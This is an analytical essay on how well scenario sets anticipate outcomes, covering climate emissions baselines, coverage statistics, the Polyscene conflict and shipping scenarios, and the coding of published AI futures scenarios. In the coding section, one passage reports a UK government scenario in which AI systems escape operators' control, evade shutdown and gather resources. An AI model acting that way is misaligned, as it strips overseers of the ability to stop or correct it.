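Later that year, Schwalm and colleagues defended RCP8.5 using a different measure, cumulative emissions. They found that total emissions since 2005 closely matched RCP8.5, and projected that the total would stay closer to RCP8.5 than to the other RCPs until 2050. The measure is reasonable because warming depends mainly on cumulative emissions.

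Cumulative emissions are slow to show that actual emissions are diverging from a scenario. Suppose emissions in a scenario grow by 2 per cent a year and actual emissions grow by 1 per cent from the same starting point. After 15 years, actual emissions are 14 per cent below the scenario, but the cumulative total is only 8 per cent below. Cumulative totals are also a poor way to tell scenarios apart. The world emitted about 168 billion tonnes of carbon between 2005 and 2020, which is close to the totals in RCP8.5, SSP3-7.0 and the medium-high IS92a.

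The projection to 2050 has a more serious problem. Burgess, Ritchie and colleagues point out in *IPCC baseline scenarios have over-projected CO2 emissions and economic growth* (2020) that it requires much higher emissions from land use, such as deforestation, than any SSP contains, to make up for fossil emissions that are lower than in RCP8.5. This objection seems decisive for anyone using RCP8.5 to describe the energy system, because the scenario's distinguishing feature is its huge use of coal, and extra deforestation cannot make that more realistic.

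### Why the baselines ran high

Burgess and colleagues also tested whether the problem went beyond RCP8.5. They compared data for 2005 to 2017 with two collections of baselines, one from the IPCC's Fifth Assessment Report (AR5) and one from the SSPs. To find the causes of any gap, they used the Kaya identity:

$$\text{CO}_2 = \text{population} \times \frac{\text{GDP}}{\text{population}} \times \frac{\text{energy}}{\text{GDP}} \times \frac{\text{CO}_2}{\text{energy}}.$$

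GDP is gross domestic product, the value of everything an economy produces. The last two factors are energy intensity and carbon intensity. Burgess and colleagues measured growth in each factor $X$ with logarithms:

$$g = 100\,\frac{\ln X_t - \ln X_{2005}}{t-2005}.$$

With this measure, the growth rates of the four factors add up to the growth rate of emissions. The error in a scenario's emissions growth is therefore the sum of its errors in the growth rates of the four factors, which shows how much each factor contributed to the error.

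Actual emissions grew more slowly than in 83 per cent of the AR5 baselines and 73 per cent of the SSP baselines. They were inside both ranges but near the low end, mainly because GDP per person grew more slowly than the modellers had assumed. Population projections were quite accurate, and global energy intensity changed about as expected. Carbon intensity was slightly lower than in most baselines.

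The baselines deliberately leave out climate policy, so real emissions should be lower than they project. This omission may explain some of the difference in carbon intensity, but it explains the shortfall in economic growth, which was the larger error, much less well.

The financial crisis explains only part of that shortfall. When Burgess and colleagues removed 2008 and 2009, the error almost disappeared in OECD countries and shrank considerably in the former Soviet Union, but it hardly changed elsewhere. They also calculated how fast economies would have to grow to catch up by 2040. If a baseline overestimated growth by $E$ percentage points a year for 15 years, the economy needs extra growth of

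$$\frac{15E}{20} = 0.75E$$

points a year for the next 20 years, on top of the growth that the baseline already assumes. Burgess and colleagues thought this unlikely, given ageing populations, debt and the chance of further crises.

Their result appears to contradict Pedersen and colleagues, who found no systematic overestimate. Most of the difference comes from the years covered. A comparison starting in 1990 includes all of the rapid growth after 1999, while one starting in 2005 misses several years of it. Pedersen and colleagues also found recent emissions growth at the low end of the SSP baselines. Both results are consistent with emissions that followed a middle path for three decades but grew more slowly than most of the newer baselines from 2005.

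### Energy demand, coal and nuclear power

Scenarios have been fairly accurate on total energy demand. World primary energy use, which counts energy before power stations and refineries convert it, rose by 15 per cent in the 1990s, within the 11 to 16 per cent range of the four SRES marker scenarios. From 1990 to 2017 it rose by 1.7 per cent a year, closest to the middle-of-the-road and regional-sustainability scenarios in IS92.

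The mix of energy sources was harder to anticipate. Pedersen and colleagues compared the growth of all non-fossil energy, which includes nuclear power, biomass and other renewables:

| Set | Period of the scenarios | Projected growth a year | Actual growth a year, to 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IS92 | 1990–2020 | 2.8–4.9% | 1.7% |
| SRES | 1990–2020 | 1.7–3.9% | 1.7% |
| SSP baselines | 2005–2020 | 0.8–2.7% | 1.8% |

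Energy supply grew by 1.7 per cent a year, which was below the whole IS92 range and at the bottom of the SRES range. Over 27 years, that rate increases supply by 58 per cent, whereas the lowest IS92 rate would have more than doubled it. Fossil fuels grew as quickly as non-fossil energy, so their share of the total stayed at about 82 per cent.

Comparisons with the older scenarios are less certain because energy accounting methods differ. Statisticians can count a nuclear plant's electricity directly, or count the heat needed to produce it, which is about three times as much. Pedersen and colleagues converted the SSP figures to the IEA's current method, but left IS92 and SRES unchanged because they could not be sure which method the original modellers had used. Multiplying nuclear energy by three doesn't change its growth rate, but it gives nuclear power more weight in the growth rate of the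 non-fossil total.

Nuclear power was one reason for the slow growth, falling short of most of the scenarios that Pedersen and colleagues examined. Pielke's *Hits and Misses* reports that nuclear generation has also been below all of the IEA's normative scenarios since 2010. These scenarios start from a goal, such as limiting warming, and work out how to reach it rather than forecast what will happen, so a shortfall may mean only that governments did not pursue the goal. Pielke writes that the IEA may simply have been too early, since there are signs of a nuclear revival.

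The high scenarios assumed far more growth in coal use than has occurred. Ritchie and Dowlatabadi questioned in 2017 whether the world had enough recoverable coal for RCP8.5, in which people turn coal into vehicle fuel once oil runs short. *The IPCC and the challenge of ex post policy evaluation* (2022) finds the same weakness in the high SSP scenarios. The return to coal they assume may have been somewhat credible when modellers built them, but it no longer is. Global coal use has since plateaued.

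### Solar power outgrew the scenarios

The clearest miss is solar power, which grew faster and became cheaper than most scenarios projected. Its cost has fallen by a factor of about 1,000 over 50 years, an average of 13 per cent a year. According to *Beyond 2050* (2025), IEA scenarios consistently underestimated the exponential growth in solar capacity.

Solar power even outpaced the IEA's 2021 plan for the world to reach net-zero emissions, a scenario designed around rapid change. PV Tech's *Solar leads the pack as renewables keep global net zero hopes alive* reports that, in a later update, the IEA said solar installations had grown by almost 50 per cent in two years and were ahead of the 2021 forecast. IEA scenarios with the same purpose therefore had too little solar power and too much nuclear power. An analyst who checked only total low-carbon electricity could miss both errors, because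 they partly cancel out.

*Will national renewable costs continue declining?* (2026) compares scenarios from integrated assessment models with a statistical forecast of solar and wind costs. Most of the scenarios have less solar and wind capacity in 2020 than the world had, and higher investment costs than today's. Some have less renewable capacity in 2040 than exists now, which would require the world to remove solar panels or wind turbines faster than it replaced them.

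Technologies tend to get cheaper as people build more of them, so a scenario with little solar power is likely to have higher solar costs. To account for this, the forecast estimates future costs for the amount of solar and wind power in each scenario, starting from the capacity observed in 2020. Even so, 85 per cent of the scenarios have solar costs above the median forecast, and more than 90 per cent are above its 25th percentile. For wind, more than 80 per cent are above the 25th percentile.

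These percentages compare scenarios with a forecast, so they don't prove the scenarios will be wrong in 2040. *Will national renewable costs continue declining?* attributes much of the gap for solar to outdated starting costs, which modellers can correct. The forecast is also much more uncertain than the spread of the scenarios suggests. Adding more scenarios from the same models might not help, because they could all start from the same outdated costs.

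### A new range in 2026

Modellers have gradually lowered their baselines in response to such changes. Van de Ven, Mittal and colleagues (2025), in *Energy and socioeconomic system transformation through a decade of IPCC-assessed scenarios*, compared the scenarios behind the IPCC's fifth and sixth assessments. Emissions in scenarios without specific climate policies fell with each generation, because modellers assumed cheaper low-carbon technology and slower economic growth. These revisions address largely the same errors that Burgess and colleagues found and that the solar record shows. Later scenarios that limit warming to between 1.5 and 2 °C had more solar and wind power and less coal, nuclear power, bioenergy and carbon capture.

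*The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7* (Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues, April 2026) is the final version of the plan for the next round of climate model runs. Like the earlier proposal, it leaves out SSP5-8.5, the successor to RCP8.5. It also finds that many of the previous low scenarios no longer fit the trends of the 2020s.

The emissions data for the new scenarios followed in September. Hausfather (2026), in *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios*, compared them with the previous set for the news site Carbon Brief:

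| Measure | Previous scenarios | New scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Highest total emissions, 2024–2100 (billion tonnes of carbon dioxide) | about 7,600 | 3,820 |
| Lowest total emissions, 2024–2100 (billion tonnes of carbon dioxide) | about 110 | 310 |
| Highest annual emissions in 2100 (billion tonnes of carbon dioxide) | 126 | 55 |
| Warming in 2100, lowest to highest scenario | 1.5–4.7 °C | 1.6–3.3 °C |

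The new range of total emissions is less than half as wide as the old one. The top fell because coal use levelled off and solar power, wind power and batteries became cheap. Even if governments repealed their climate policies, coal use would be unlikely to grow as it does in RCP8.5. The bottom rose because the lowest previous scenario, SSP1-1.9, assumed that emissions would start to fall rapidly in 2020, which did not happen. Modellers also updated the assumptions about society, and income per person in 2100 is now 10 to 25 per cent lower in most of the SSPs.

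Some critics of RCP8.5 say that it was never plausible, so dropping it is no evidence of progress on emissions. Hausfather, Peters and Forster partly agree. Expected warming in 2100 is about 1.7 °C lower under the new medium scenario, which continues current policies, than under RCP8.5. They attribute about 1 °C of this difference to the choice of an extreme scenario as the reference, because the average baseline in the IPCC's latest database has about that much less warming than RCP8.5. They attribute the other 0.7 °C, the difference between that average baseline and the medium scenario, to progress in policy and technology. The division is approximate, because nobody can observe how emissions would have developed without that progress.

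It is too early to test the new range. The modellers matched all the scenarios to observed emissions up to 2023 and kept them close to recent trends until 2025, so the scenarios begin to separate only after 2026.

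## Why covering the chosen variables may not cover what happens

Nobody can yet check the new climate scenarios against events, so planners have to rely on the range they span. To conclude from a set's wide span that the future will resemble one of its scenarios, a planner needs four premises:

1. The chosen variables include everything that matters to the decision.
2. The model behind the scenarios can produce whatever may happen.
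3. The range of each variable is wide enough.
4. Every combination within those ranges is close to one of the scenarios.

Space coverage is relevant only to the last premise, and only if the analyst measures it by distance, as the coverage radius does. The other three premises concern what she left out of the space, so measurements inside the space can't confirm them.

Suppose the energy analyst has a scenario at the centre of her square, with demand of 600 exajoules and a low-carbon share of 60 per cent. In 2050 both figures turn out exactly right, but a war has closed the main shipping route for oil and gas. On her two variables, the distance between the scenario and the outcome is zero. If she had included a third variable for disruption of the fuel trade, and the scenario and outcome differed by 0.8 on it, the distance would be 0.8. Adding a variable never reduces the distance between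 two futures if the other weights stay the same, so her distance is only a lower limit on how much they differ.

The model can also limit what the scenarios cover. If it works in ten-year steps, it can't produce a two-year price shock, however many times an analyst runs it. Ranges can be too narrow even for a variable that everyone agrees to include, as they were for the growth of solar power.

### Inside every range but outside the set

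The last premise can fail even when the other three hold. In the example about weights, the three candidate scenarios have demand of 440 exajoules in A, 760 in B and 520 in C, with low-carbon shares of 36, 52 and 92 per cent. If the world in 2050 used 740 exajoules, 88 per cent of it low-carbon, both values would be inside the ranges of the set. But the outcome would lie well outside the triangle formed by joining the three scenarios in the square, in the empty corner beyond the line from B to C.

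The triangle is the convex hull of the set, which contains every weighted average of the scenarios. A point $x$ is inside if

$$x = \lambda_A x_A + \lambda_B x_B + \lambda_C x_C, \qquad \lambda_A+\lambda_B+\lambda_C = 1,$$

with no negative weights. The outcome's rescaled position is (0.85, 0.85), and the only weights that produce it are −0.47, 0.76 and 0.71. The table compares it with a milder outcome.

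| Measure | 560 exajoules, 60% low-carbon | 740 exajoules, 88% low-carbon |
|---|---|---|
| Demand inside its range | yes | yes |
| Low-carbon share inside its range | yes | yes |
| Inside the triangle | yes | no |
| Distance to the nearest scenario | 0.41 | 0.45 |
| Low-carbon energy needed (exajoules) | 336 | 651 |

The scenarios need 158, 395 and 478 exajoules of low-carbon energy, so the second outcome requires over a third more than the highest of them. A planner who had sized the electricity grid for the most demanding scenario would be far short, even though both variables stayed within their ranges.

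An outcome can lie inside the hull without resembling any of the scenarios. The milder outcome is a mixture of A, B and C, but it is almost as far from its nearest scenario as the outcome outside the triangle is.

With many variables, the hull test becomes too strict to be useful. Judd, Smith and Weisheimer (2007), in *How good is an ensemble at capturing truth?*, point out that a hull has no volume unless scenarios outnumber variables. Four scenarios therefore enclose no volume in a space of five variables. *Modeling Generalization in Machine Learning* (2020) calls computing the hull useless when variables outnumber data points, because a new point will almost never fall inside. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, argue that with more than 100 variables, new data almost surely fall outside the hull of the existing data,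 even when the collection is large.

A scenario set is therefore not at fault when the outcome falls outside its hull in such a space. Analysts can apply the hull test to two or three variables that matter jointly to a decision. For more variables, Judd and colleagues use the bounding box, which contains every combination of values within the variables' separate ranges. Two scenarios are enough to define a box, but it also includes empty corners like the one beyond B and C.

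### A benchmark for range checks

Checking an old scenario set against events requires knowing how many hits to expect. Suppose the outcome were one more draw from the process that produced the $n$ scenarios. The outcome and the scenarios would then be exchangeable, meaning that nothing distinguishes one from the other. When all $n+1$ values are put in order, the outcome is equally likely to take any of the $n+1$ positions. *GenCast* (2023) explains that weather forecasters use the same reasoning to test ensembles. If the actual weather lands in some positions more often than in others, the ensemble is biased or has the wrong spread.

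The outcome is outside the range only if it comes first or last, so

$$P(\text{inside}) = 1-\frac{2}{n+1} = \frac{n-1}{n+1}.$$

This holds for a distribution of any shape, as long as there are no ties. For $m$ independent variables, the probability that all of them fall inside is $\left(\frac{n-1}{n+1}\right)^m$.

| Scenarios | One variable inside | Five independent variables all inside |
|---|---|---|
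| 3 | 50% | 3% |
| 4 | 60% | 8% |
| 7 | 75% | 24% |
| 10 | 82% | 37% |
| 40 | 95% | 78% |
| 195 | 99% | 95% |

A set of four scenarios would miss the outcome on a single variable 40 per cent of the time, so one miss is weak evidence that the set was poorly made. With five independent variables, it would miss on at least one 92 per cent of the time. That figure falls when the variables move together, because a set that covers the outcome on one variable then tends to cover it on the others. If all five moved in perfect step, the figure would be 40 per cent.

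The benchmark also helps in judging successes. Global emissions stayed inside the range of the six IS92 scenarios, but six exchangeable scenarios would achieve that 71 per cent of the time. The range of the 1,000 inflow forecasts for the Daecheong reservoir should have contained the actual inflow 99.8 per cent of the time but did so only 64 per cent of the time, a gap that chance can hardly explain.

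In *Probabilistic day-ahead forecasting of system-level renewable energy and electricity demand*, a set of 100 joint scenarios for one day contained the actual electricity demand but missed solar generation at noon and 2 pm and wind generation at 9 pm and 11 pm. The paper takes this as a sign that 100 scenarios were not enough. However, if the hours were independent, 100 exchangeable scenarios would contain all 24 hourly wind values only 62 per cent of the time. The true figure is higher because neighbouring hours are related, but the example comes from a day with large forecast errors, so a few missed hours are weak evidence about the method.

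### Why real sets break the assumption

Scenario teams don't draw their scenarios at random, and the future is not another submission to their database. Judd and colleagues give a formula that shows how much this can matter. Let $p$ be the probability that a scenario from the team's process lies below the actual outcome. A set of $n$ independent scenarios then contains the outcome with probability

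$$P(\text{inside}) = 1-p^n-(1-p)^n,$$

because it misses only if every scenario is too low or every scenario is too high. If the outcome is in the middle of what the team would produce, $p$ is 0.5 and four scenarios contain it 88 per cent of the time. If nine in ten of the team's scenarios would be too low, the figure drops to 34 per cent, and if 99 in 100 would be, to 4 per cent. (Averaging over all values of $p$ gives the benchmark again.)

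More scenarios help if the bias is moderate. With 40 scenarios, the last two figures rise to 99 and 33 per cent. But if every model starts from the same outdated solar cost, $p$ may be 1, and then no number of scenarios is enough.

Too little spread among the scenarios has a similar effect. In Judd and colleagues' calculations for bell-shaped distributions, the range of 39 scenarios contains the outcome for a single variable 95 per cent of the time if the scenarios and the outcomes vary equally. If the outcomes vary 1.2 times as much as the scenarios, it takes 95 scenarios to reach the same rate.

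Other departures raise the hit rate. Scenario teams often include a high and a low case on purpose, so their four scenarios usually span a wider range than four random ones would. Near-duplicates lower the hit rate, because 40 scenarios made up of ten sets of four copies have the same benchmark as ten scenarios, 82 per cent instead of 95.

There is also only one history to check against. If emissions are inside a range in 2017, they will probably be inside it in 2018, so 28 years of data provide far fewer than 28 independent tests. The benchmark is therefore best used as a reference point for discussing a result, not as a pass mark.

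### A range wide enough to contain anything

An analyst can always capture the outcome by widening the range. If she lets world energy demand in 2050 run from 0 to 2,000 exajoules, the range will almost certainly contain the actual value, but it will be too wide to help anyone plan a grid. Judd and colleagues make the same point about weather ensembles, which could capture any target if forecasters spread them widely enough.

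Forecasters deal with this by judging calibration and sharpness together. A forecast is calibrated if events occur as often as it implies, and sharp if it is narrow. The continuous ranked probability score combines the two. For scenarios $x_1,\dots,x_n$ with equal weights and an outcome $y$, it is

$$\text{CRPS} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j} |x_j-y| \;-\; \frac{1}{2n^2}\sum_{j,k}|x_j-x_k|,$$

and a lower score is better. For a single forecast it equals the error. The table scores four ways of anticipating demand of 740 exajoules.

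| Scenarios for demand (exajoules) | Width | Contains 740 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1,000, 2,000 | 2,000 | yes | 309 |
| 440, 520, 760 | 320 | yes | 109 |
| 560, 600, 640 | 80 | no | 122 |
| 600 only | 0 | no | 140 |

The widest set contains the outcome but has by far the worst score.

*Empirical prediction intervals improve energy forecasting* (Kaack, Apt and colleagues, 2017) used this score to test the *Annual Energy Outlook*, in which the US Energy Information Administration publishes a reference projection and several alternative scenarios. For 18 quantities, including natural gas prices and electricity sales, it compared the scenarios in the 2003 to 2014 editions with a bell curve around the reference projection, whose width was based on the agency's past forecast errors. The bell curve scored better for all 18 quantities. The scenarios scored only slightly better than the reference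 projection alone, and for electricity sales their range was visibly narrower than past errors suggested.

This score treats the scenarios as equally likely, though scenario writers typically don't intend any probabilities. Kaack and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that scenarios are easy to misinterpret. Their result is good evidence against treating the spread of these scenarios as a measure of uncertainty, but weaker evidence against using them to explore particular assumptions, such as a high oil price.

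Their remedy also requires a long record of past forecasts. The agency had published forecasts for more than 30 years, but Kaack and colleagues call the sample very small. A team writing its first scenarios for 2050 has no past errors to calculate a range from.

Such a team can at least make later checks more informative by publishing the width of each range and the distance measure it used. Whoever checks the set should then report the result for each variable, the joint result and the distance to the nearest scenario. For A, B and C, they would report that both variables fell within their ranges, which covered 80 and 70 per cent of what the analyst allowed, but that the joint outcome fell outside the hull and was 0.45 from the nearest scenario. This is much more useful than reporting only that both variables stayed within range.

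### Which wars were five events away

The conflict set from the planning software Polyscene, published in October 2026, allows a rare check on scenarios that a computer generated from a stated starting point. The five pairs of countries it put at war included the three pairs that had fought by January 2026.

Polyscene works from a list of 65 kinds of event, such as threats, sanctions and strikes. Each pair of countries is neutral, tense, hostile or in conflict. Abdelwahed and colleagues set the starting positions from a week of computer-coded news reports. A war needs a mobilisation and a strike, and also a threat if the pair is not yet hostile. Each action has to serve the acting country's aims or respond to another country, and has to connect with the rest of the story. The software returns one scenario for every combination of wars that it can reach within five events.

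Fifteen pairs allow 32,768 combinations of war and peace, and Polyscene reached eight of them, or 0.02 per cent. A set can therefore cover very little of the space and still include important events, if its rules select the right part.

How impressive the three hits are depends on the comparison:

| Five pairs drawn at random from | Chance of including all three wars | Chance without Iran–United States |
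|---|---|---|
| All 15 pairs | 2% | 10% |
| The seven pairs already tense or hostile | 29% | 48% |

The lower row is the fairer test. All five of Polyscene's war pairs were among the seven that the news data already showed as tense or hostile, and a person could have picked out those seven by reading the news.

The right-hand column leaves out the most doubtful war, the exchange between Iran and the United States from 22 to 24 June 2025. The software starts a pair "in conflict" only if each side had at least 280 reported uses of force in one week. For the later check, Abdelwahed and colleagues counted any case in which each side struck the other's forces or territory, so this exchange counts as a war just as Russia's invasion of Ukraine does.

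Expert opinion is another baseline. In November 2020 the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, asked foreign policy experts about conflicts that might break out or escalate in 2021. *Conflicts to Watch in 2021* (Stares, 2021) lists nine top-tier risks, including an armed confrontation between Iran and the United States or one of its allies. That description covers two of the three wars. A Russian attack on Ukraine was not among the nine, which counts in Polyscene's favour, although the experts were looking only one year ahead. But the danger was already known. The council's list for 2015 had included both an intensified Ukraine–Russia crisis and Israeli strikes on Iran (HuffPost, 2014). By November 2021, the experts it surveyed were again worried about Russia and Ukraine (Council on Foreign Relations, 2022).

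Hindsight is harder to rule out. Abdelwahed and colleagues took some precautions against it by setting the conflict thresholds using news from 2020 and basing their event types on a classification from 2002. But they chose the six countries after the wars had begun, and five of the six fought in them. They also compiled tables of alliances, military reach and "revisionist" states, and anyone compiling such tables in 2026 already knows which state invaded its neighbour in 2022. They present the comparison as an illustration, not a standalone test. For a real test, they could publish a scenario set for today's date, using countries that someone else picks, and later compare it with what happened.

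The results are more mixed for combinations of pairs than for pairs counted separately. One of the eight outcomes has Russia and Ukraine at war and every other pair at peace, which matches most of the period after February 2022. But in June 2025 all three wars were under way at once, and no scenario contains that combination. The nearest has Iran fighting both Israel and the United States, so it is wrong about only one of the 15 pairs, Russia and Ukraine. Even allowing seven events doesn't produce all three wars, because each of the new outcomes has only two.

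The routes to war can also be odd. In the scenario that ends with Russia attacking Ukraine, Ukraine first appeals for support to Iran, which the starting data classed as hostile to Ukraine. A planner using this scenario would have considered the right war but been misled about its warning signs.

### The factory stops that the Suez set missed

Abdelwahed and colleagues also applied Polyscene to four shipping routes, again starting from January 2021. For the Suez Canal, they imagined a European manufacturer that imports parts from Asia. Three variables describe the outcome: whether the canal is closed, whether container lines have diverted, and whether the manufacturer has stopped a production line.

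The set contains a closure, a diversion, and both together. The combination matches the week in March 2021 when the container ship *Ever Given* blocked the canal. Abdelwahed and colleagues rightly don't count this match as a success, because they used that blockage to set their thresholds. The diversion matches what container lines did from December 2023, after attacks on ships in the Red Sea. But in the scenario, the cause is a blockage that the authorities later clear.

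In January 2024, Tesla, Volvo Cars, Suzuki and Michelin halted European plants because diverted ships were bringing their parts and materials late. The set has no such outcome, which is a serious omission because the exercise was meant to show how a disruption would affect the manufacturer's parts. In the model, a factory stops only after a disruption, three late deliveries and two withdrawals from its stock of parts, which takes more than the five events allowed. A longer limit might eventually add this outcome, but the Suez set has the same three outcomes at seven events as at five.

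The set is also less impressive than it looks. Its three outcomes are all the combinations of closure and diversion except "neither", so an analyst who ignored factory stops could have listed them without software. Polyscene's contribution was a chain of events leading to each outcome.

A scenario can match what happens on the chosen variables and still prepare a planner for the wrong thing. The Panama Canal set includes a diversion, and the shipping company Maersk did divert one service from January 2024, during a drought. But Maersk moved the cargo across Panama by rail, which the model doesn't include. In the scenario, a blockage sends the ships around the southern tip of South America, a far longer trip.

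Across the four routes, excluding the *Ever Given*, four of the outcomes that the variables can describe had occurred by January 2026. The sets contained three of these, along with eight outcomes that had not occurred. In scenario discovery terms, case coverage was 75 per cent (three of four) and density was 27 per cent (three of eleven).

All three outcomes for the Strait of Hormuz were among those eight. Eight weeks after the checking period ended, the United States and Israel began an air war against Iran, and Iran has largely blocked the strait since. MarineLink's *US-Iran Attacks Escalation Chokes Hormuz Shipping* (2026) reports that 11 vessels crossed it on one day in July, compared with a pre-war average of 125. In Polyscene's starting data, a route counts as closed when traffic falls below 35 per cent of normal and the news reports enough incidents. Traffic that day was 9 per cent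 of the pre-war average. By the spring, a closure scenario that had counted as a miss on New Year's Day described the most important event on any of the four routes.

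## Coding published AI scenarios to find combinations they leave out

Most published AI scenarios are stories. To measure the distance between two stories, or find combinations they leave out, an analyst first has to describe both using the same variables, which social scientists call coding. The Ha Long participants didn't need this step because they chose their factor levels before writing the narratives. With AI, the narratives already exist, so the analyst has to infer the levels from the text.

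### How the AI scenarios came about

*AI 2027*, the best-known AI scenario, is a single story with two endings. Kokotajlo, Lifland and their co-authors say they wrote it without aiming for a particular ending, scrapping it and starting again many times until they found the result plausible. This became the "race" ending. They then added a "slowdown" ending from roughly the same premises because they also wanted to show a more hopeful outcome. The scenario's stated goal is predictive accuracy, so its lack of variety is not a fault.

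In 2026 the same team published *AI 2040: Plan A*, which sets out what they think should happen. In Rodriguez and Cox's summary, the United States and China agree on a verified ban on runaway "intelligence explosions", in which AI improves itself ever faster, and superintelligence arrives only in 2040. Lawfare calls the method "scenario scrutiny", which means testing a policy proposal by writing out in detail how it might work.

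In 2025, RAND also explored eight outcomes of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. The main differences between them are whether a few actors or many develop AGI and whether the result favours the United States. geopolitic.ro (2025) reprints RAND's summary of three of them. In "Cold War 2", decentralised development strengthens America's rivals, especially China. In "The New '90s", centralised development strengthens the United States. In "The Corked Bottle", the world halts AGI development after a large-scale malfunction. *AI National Security Scenarios* came out of a one-day exercise that CIGI, a Canadian think tank, held with Canada's Privy Council Office in spring 2025.

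Two teams worked more systematically, listing combinations and removing the ones they didn't want. The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) updates a set from 2023. In 2023, the office chose five uncertainties with two extreme outcomes each, making 32 combinations. It tested every outcome against every other, which left 13 combinations, and experts voted for the five they considered most diverse and informative. The 2026 version has six uncertainties, each scored from 1 to 5.

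The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, began with 25 parameters and narrowed them to nine yes-or-no questions, such as whether AI can speed up AI research at least threefold. These questions have 512 possible combinations of answers. CFG discarded the combinations it considered inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, and sorted the rest into about ten groups. After expert feedback, it produced five scenarios with alternative endings. CFG places the five on two axes, the speed of AI progress and the concentration of development.

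RAND, CFG and the Government Office for Science all vary how concentrated AI development is in their scenarios. An analyst who takes her variables from these scenarios will find concentration well covered, but may miss a variable that every team held constant.

### What the reviews compare

In *Scenarios in Computing Research*, Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2025) coded a larger body of work for a different purpose. They searched the Association for Computing Machinery's digital library for papers published between January 2015 and January 2025 that used scenarios to explore emerging technologies. They kept 59 of 555 records and sorted those by aim.

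| Main aim of the scenarios | Papers |
|---|---|
| Learn what stakeholders need and value | 22 |
| Help marginalised groups imagine technological futures | 12 |
| Prompt ethical reflection | 10 |
| Anticipate threats and risks | 10 |
| Explore reactions to novel technologies | 5 |

Twenty-one of the 59 papers were mainly about AI, and all but one of those appeared in 2022 or later. People without a professional background in the technology wrote or helped write the scenarios in 47 per cent of all 59 papers. These figures cover why computing researchers use scenarios and whom they involve, but not which futures the papers describe, so they can't be used to find futures the papers leave out.

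The review also shows how hard it is to collect scenarios. The papers use six names for the method, and more than half call it "speculative design". Of the 436 records that Barnett and colleagues rejected after reading the title and abstract, 183 mentioned scenarios but weren't about building them. Many described test situations for things like self-driving cars. A keyword search for AI futures would probably also miss some scenarios and return many irrelevant papers. The review's search did not cover policy reports such as RAND's.

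Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, review how people forecast AGI. They find that forecasts from different methods have all moved towards earlier dates. But the field has no resolved AGI forecasts to calibrate against and few independent checks of its influential models. They advise planners to use forecasts to structure scenarios, and to focus on futures that are plausible, consequential and poorly prepared for.

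The review by Sarma and colleagues largely assumes that investment and progress will continue, and it mentions a long stagnation without developing it as a scenario. This gap is easy to find because they acknowledge it, but most authors don't list the futures they set aside.

Sarma and colleagues point to a 2025 RAND paper by Chessen and Chowdhury as a way to compare scenarios. It proposes dimensions such as how centralised ownership is and how fast AI improves after reaching human level. CFG and the Government Office for Science have also placed their own scenarios on axes. An outside coder, however, has to score from the text alone, without the authors' knowledge of what they meant.

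### From a story to a row of levels

An analyst who wants to code scenarios from several teams can work through six steps:

1. She chooses the variables before she reads the scenarios, ideally from a source that none of the teams used.
2. She defines each level in words and decides which parts of a document count.
3. She records "not stated" as a separate code instead of guessing.
4. A second person codes every scenario independently, and she reports how often they agree.
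5. She marks endings of the same story as related.
6. She repeats the exercise with other lists of variables.

The definitions in the second step can decide the result. "Openness", for example, could mean that developers publish their models' weights, the trained parameters that anyone with enough computing power could then run, or that they are frank about their research. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of *Plan A*, wants companies to be transparent about everything except the weights. *Plan A* is therefore closed under the first definition but more open than almost any other scenario under the second. A document can also be inconsistent. The Government Office for Science gives its "Slow Burn" scenario a 4 for security in the heading but around 5 in the description of the chart.

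For the fourth step, the usual measure is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance. With $p_o$ for the share of decisions on which the coders agree and $p_e$ for the share expected by chance,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

Coding five scenarios on six variables requires 30 decisions. If two coders agree on 24 of them and each uses three levels equally often, $p_o$ is 0.80, $p_e$ is 0.33 and kappa is 0.70. Barnett and colleagues reached a kappa of 0.94 when two of them screened abstracts in rounds of 50, after which one person screened the remaining 355. Deciding whether a paper belongs in a review is easier than judging whether a fictional government is cooperative, so scenario coders would probably disagree more.

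The fifth step matters whenever the analyst reports shares. The two endings of *AI 2027* have most of their premises in common, and some of CFG's scenarios have the same opening years and then diverge at an event. If she counted every ending as independent evidence that many experts expect fast progress, she would repeat the mistake of treating a database of submissions as a sample.

### Five British scenarios on six variables

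The five scenarios from the Government Office for Science are a good test case because each has a full narrative organised under the same headings. The coding below uses six variables with three levels each. It is the author's illustration, and no second coder has checked it.

| Variable | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pace of AI progress | slows | continues | takes off |
| Leading developers | one or two | several | many |
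| International cooperation | low | medium | high |
| Systems act as intended | often not | with lapses | mostly |
| Economic gains | go to a minority | mixed | broad |
| Open-weight models | far behind the best | catching up | nearly level |

The levels for pace and cooperation are based on the office's own scores. Scores of 1 and 2 are the lowest level, 3 is the middle, and 4 and 5 are the highest. The other levels come from the narratives.

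| Scenario | Pace | Developers | Cooperation | As intended | Gains | Open models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | not stated | 2 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Augmented Growth | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Transformation Economy | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Some of these codes were easy to assign. In Transformation Economy, two American companies lead, open-weight models are about 18 months behind, and a minority of professionals and asset owners take most of the gains. Other codes are open to dispute. In Open Frontier, operators occasionally lose control of AI systems, which then evade shutdown and gather resources. The code is "with lapses" because of the word "occasionally", but a coder who gave more weight to the harm would choose "often not". Slow Burn doesn't state how many leading developers there are, so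 the code "several" is inferred from its account of large companies surviving a market crash and competing on price.

Six variables with three levels have $3^6 = 729$ combinations, so five scenarios can cover at most 0.7 per cent of them. That figure would look bad for any readable set. A more useful count looks at two variables at a time. There are 15 ways to choose two of the six variables, and each choice has nine combinations of levels:

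$$\binom{6}{2} \times 3^2 = 15 \times 9 = 135 \text{ level pairs.}$$

Software testers use the same count to choose test cases, because many faults appear only when two particular settings are combined. One scenario covers 15 level pairs, so five scenarios cover at most 75, or 56 per cent of the total.

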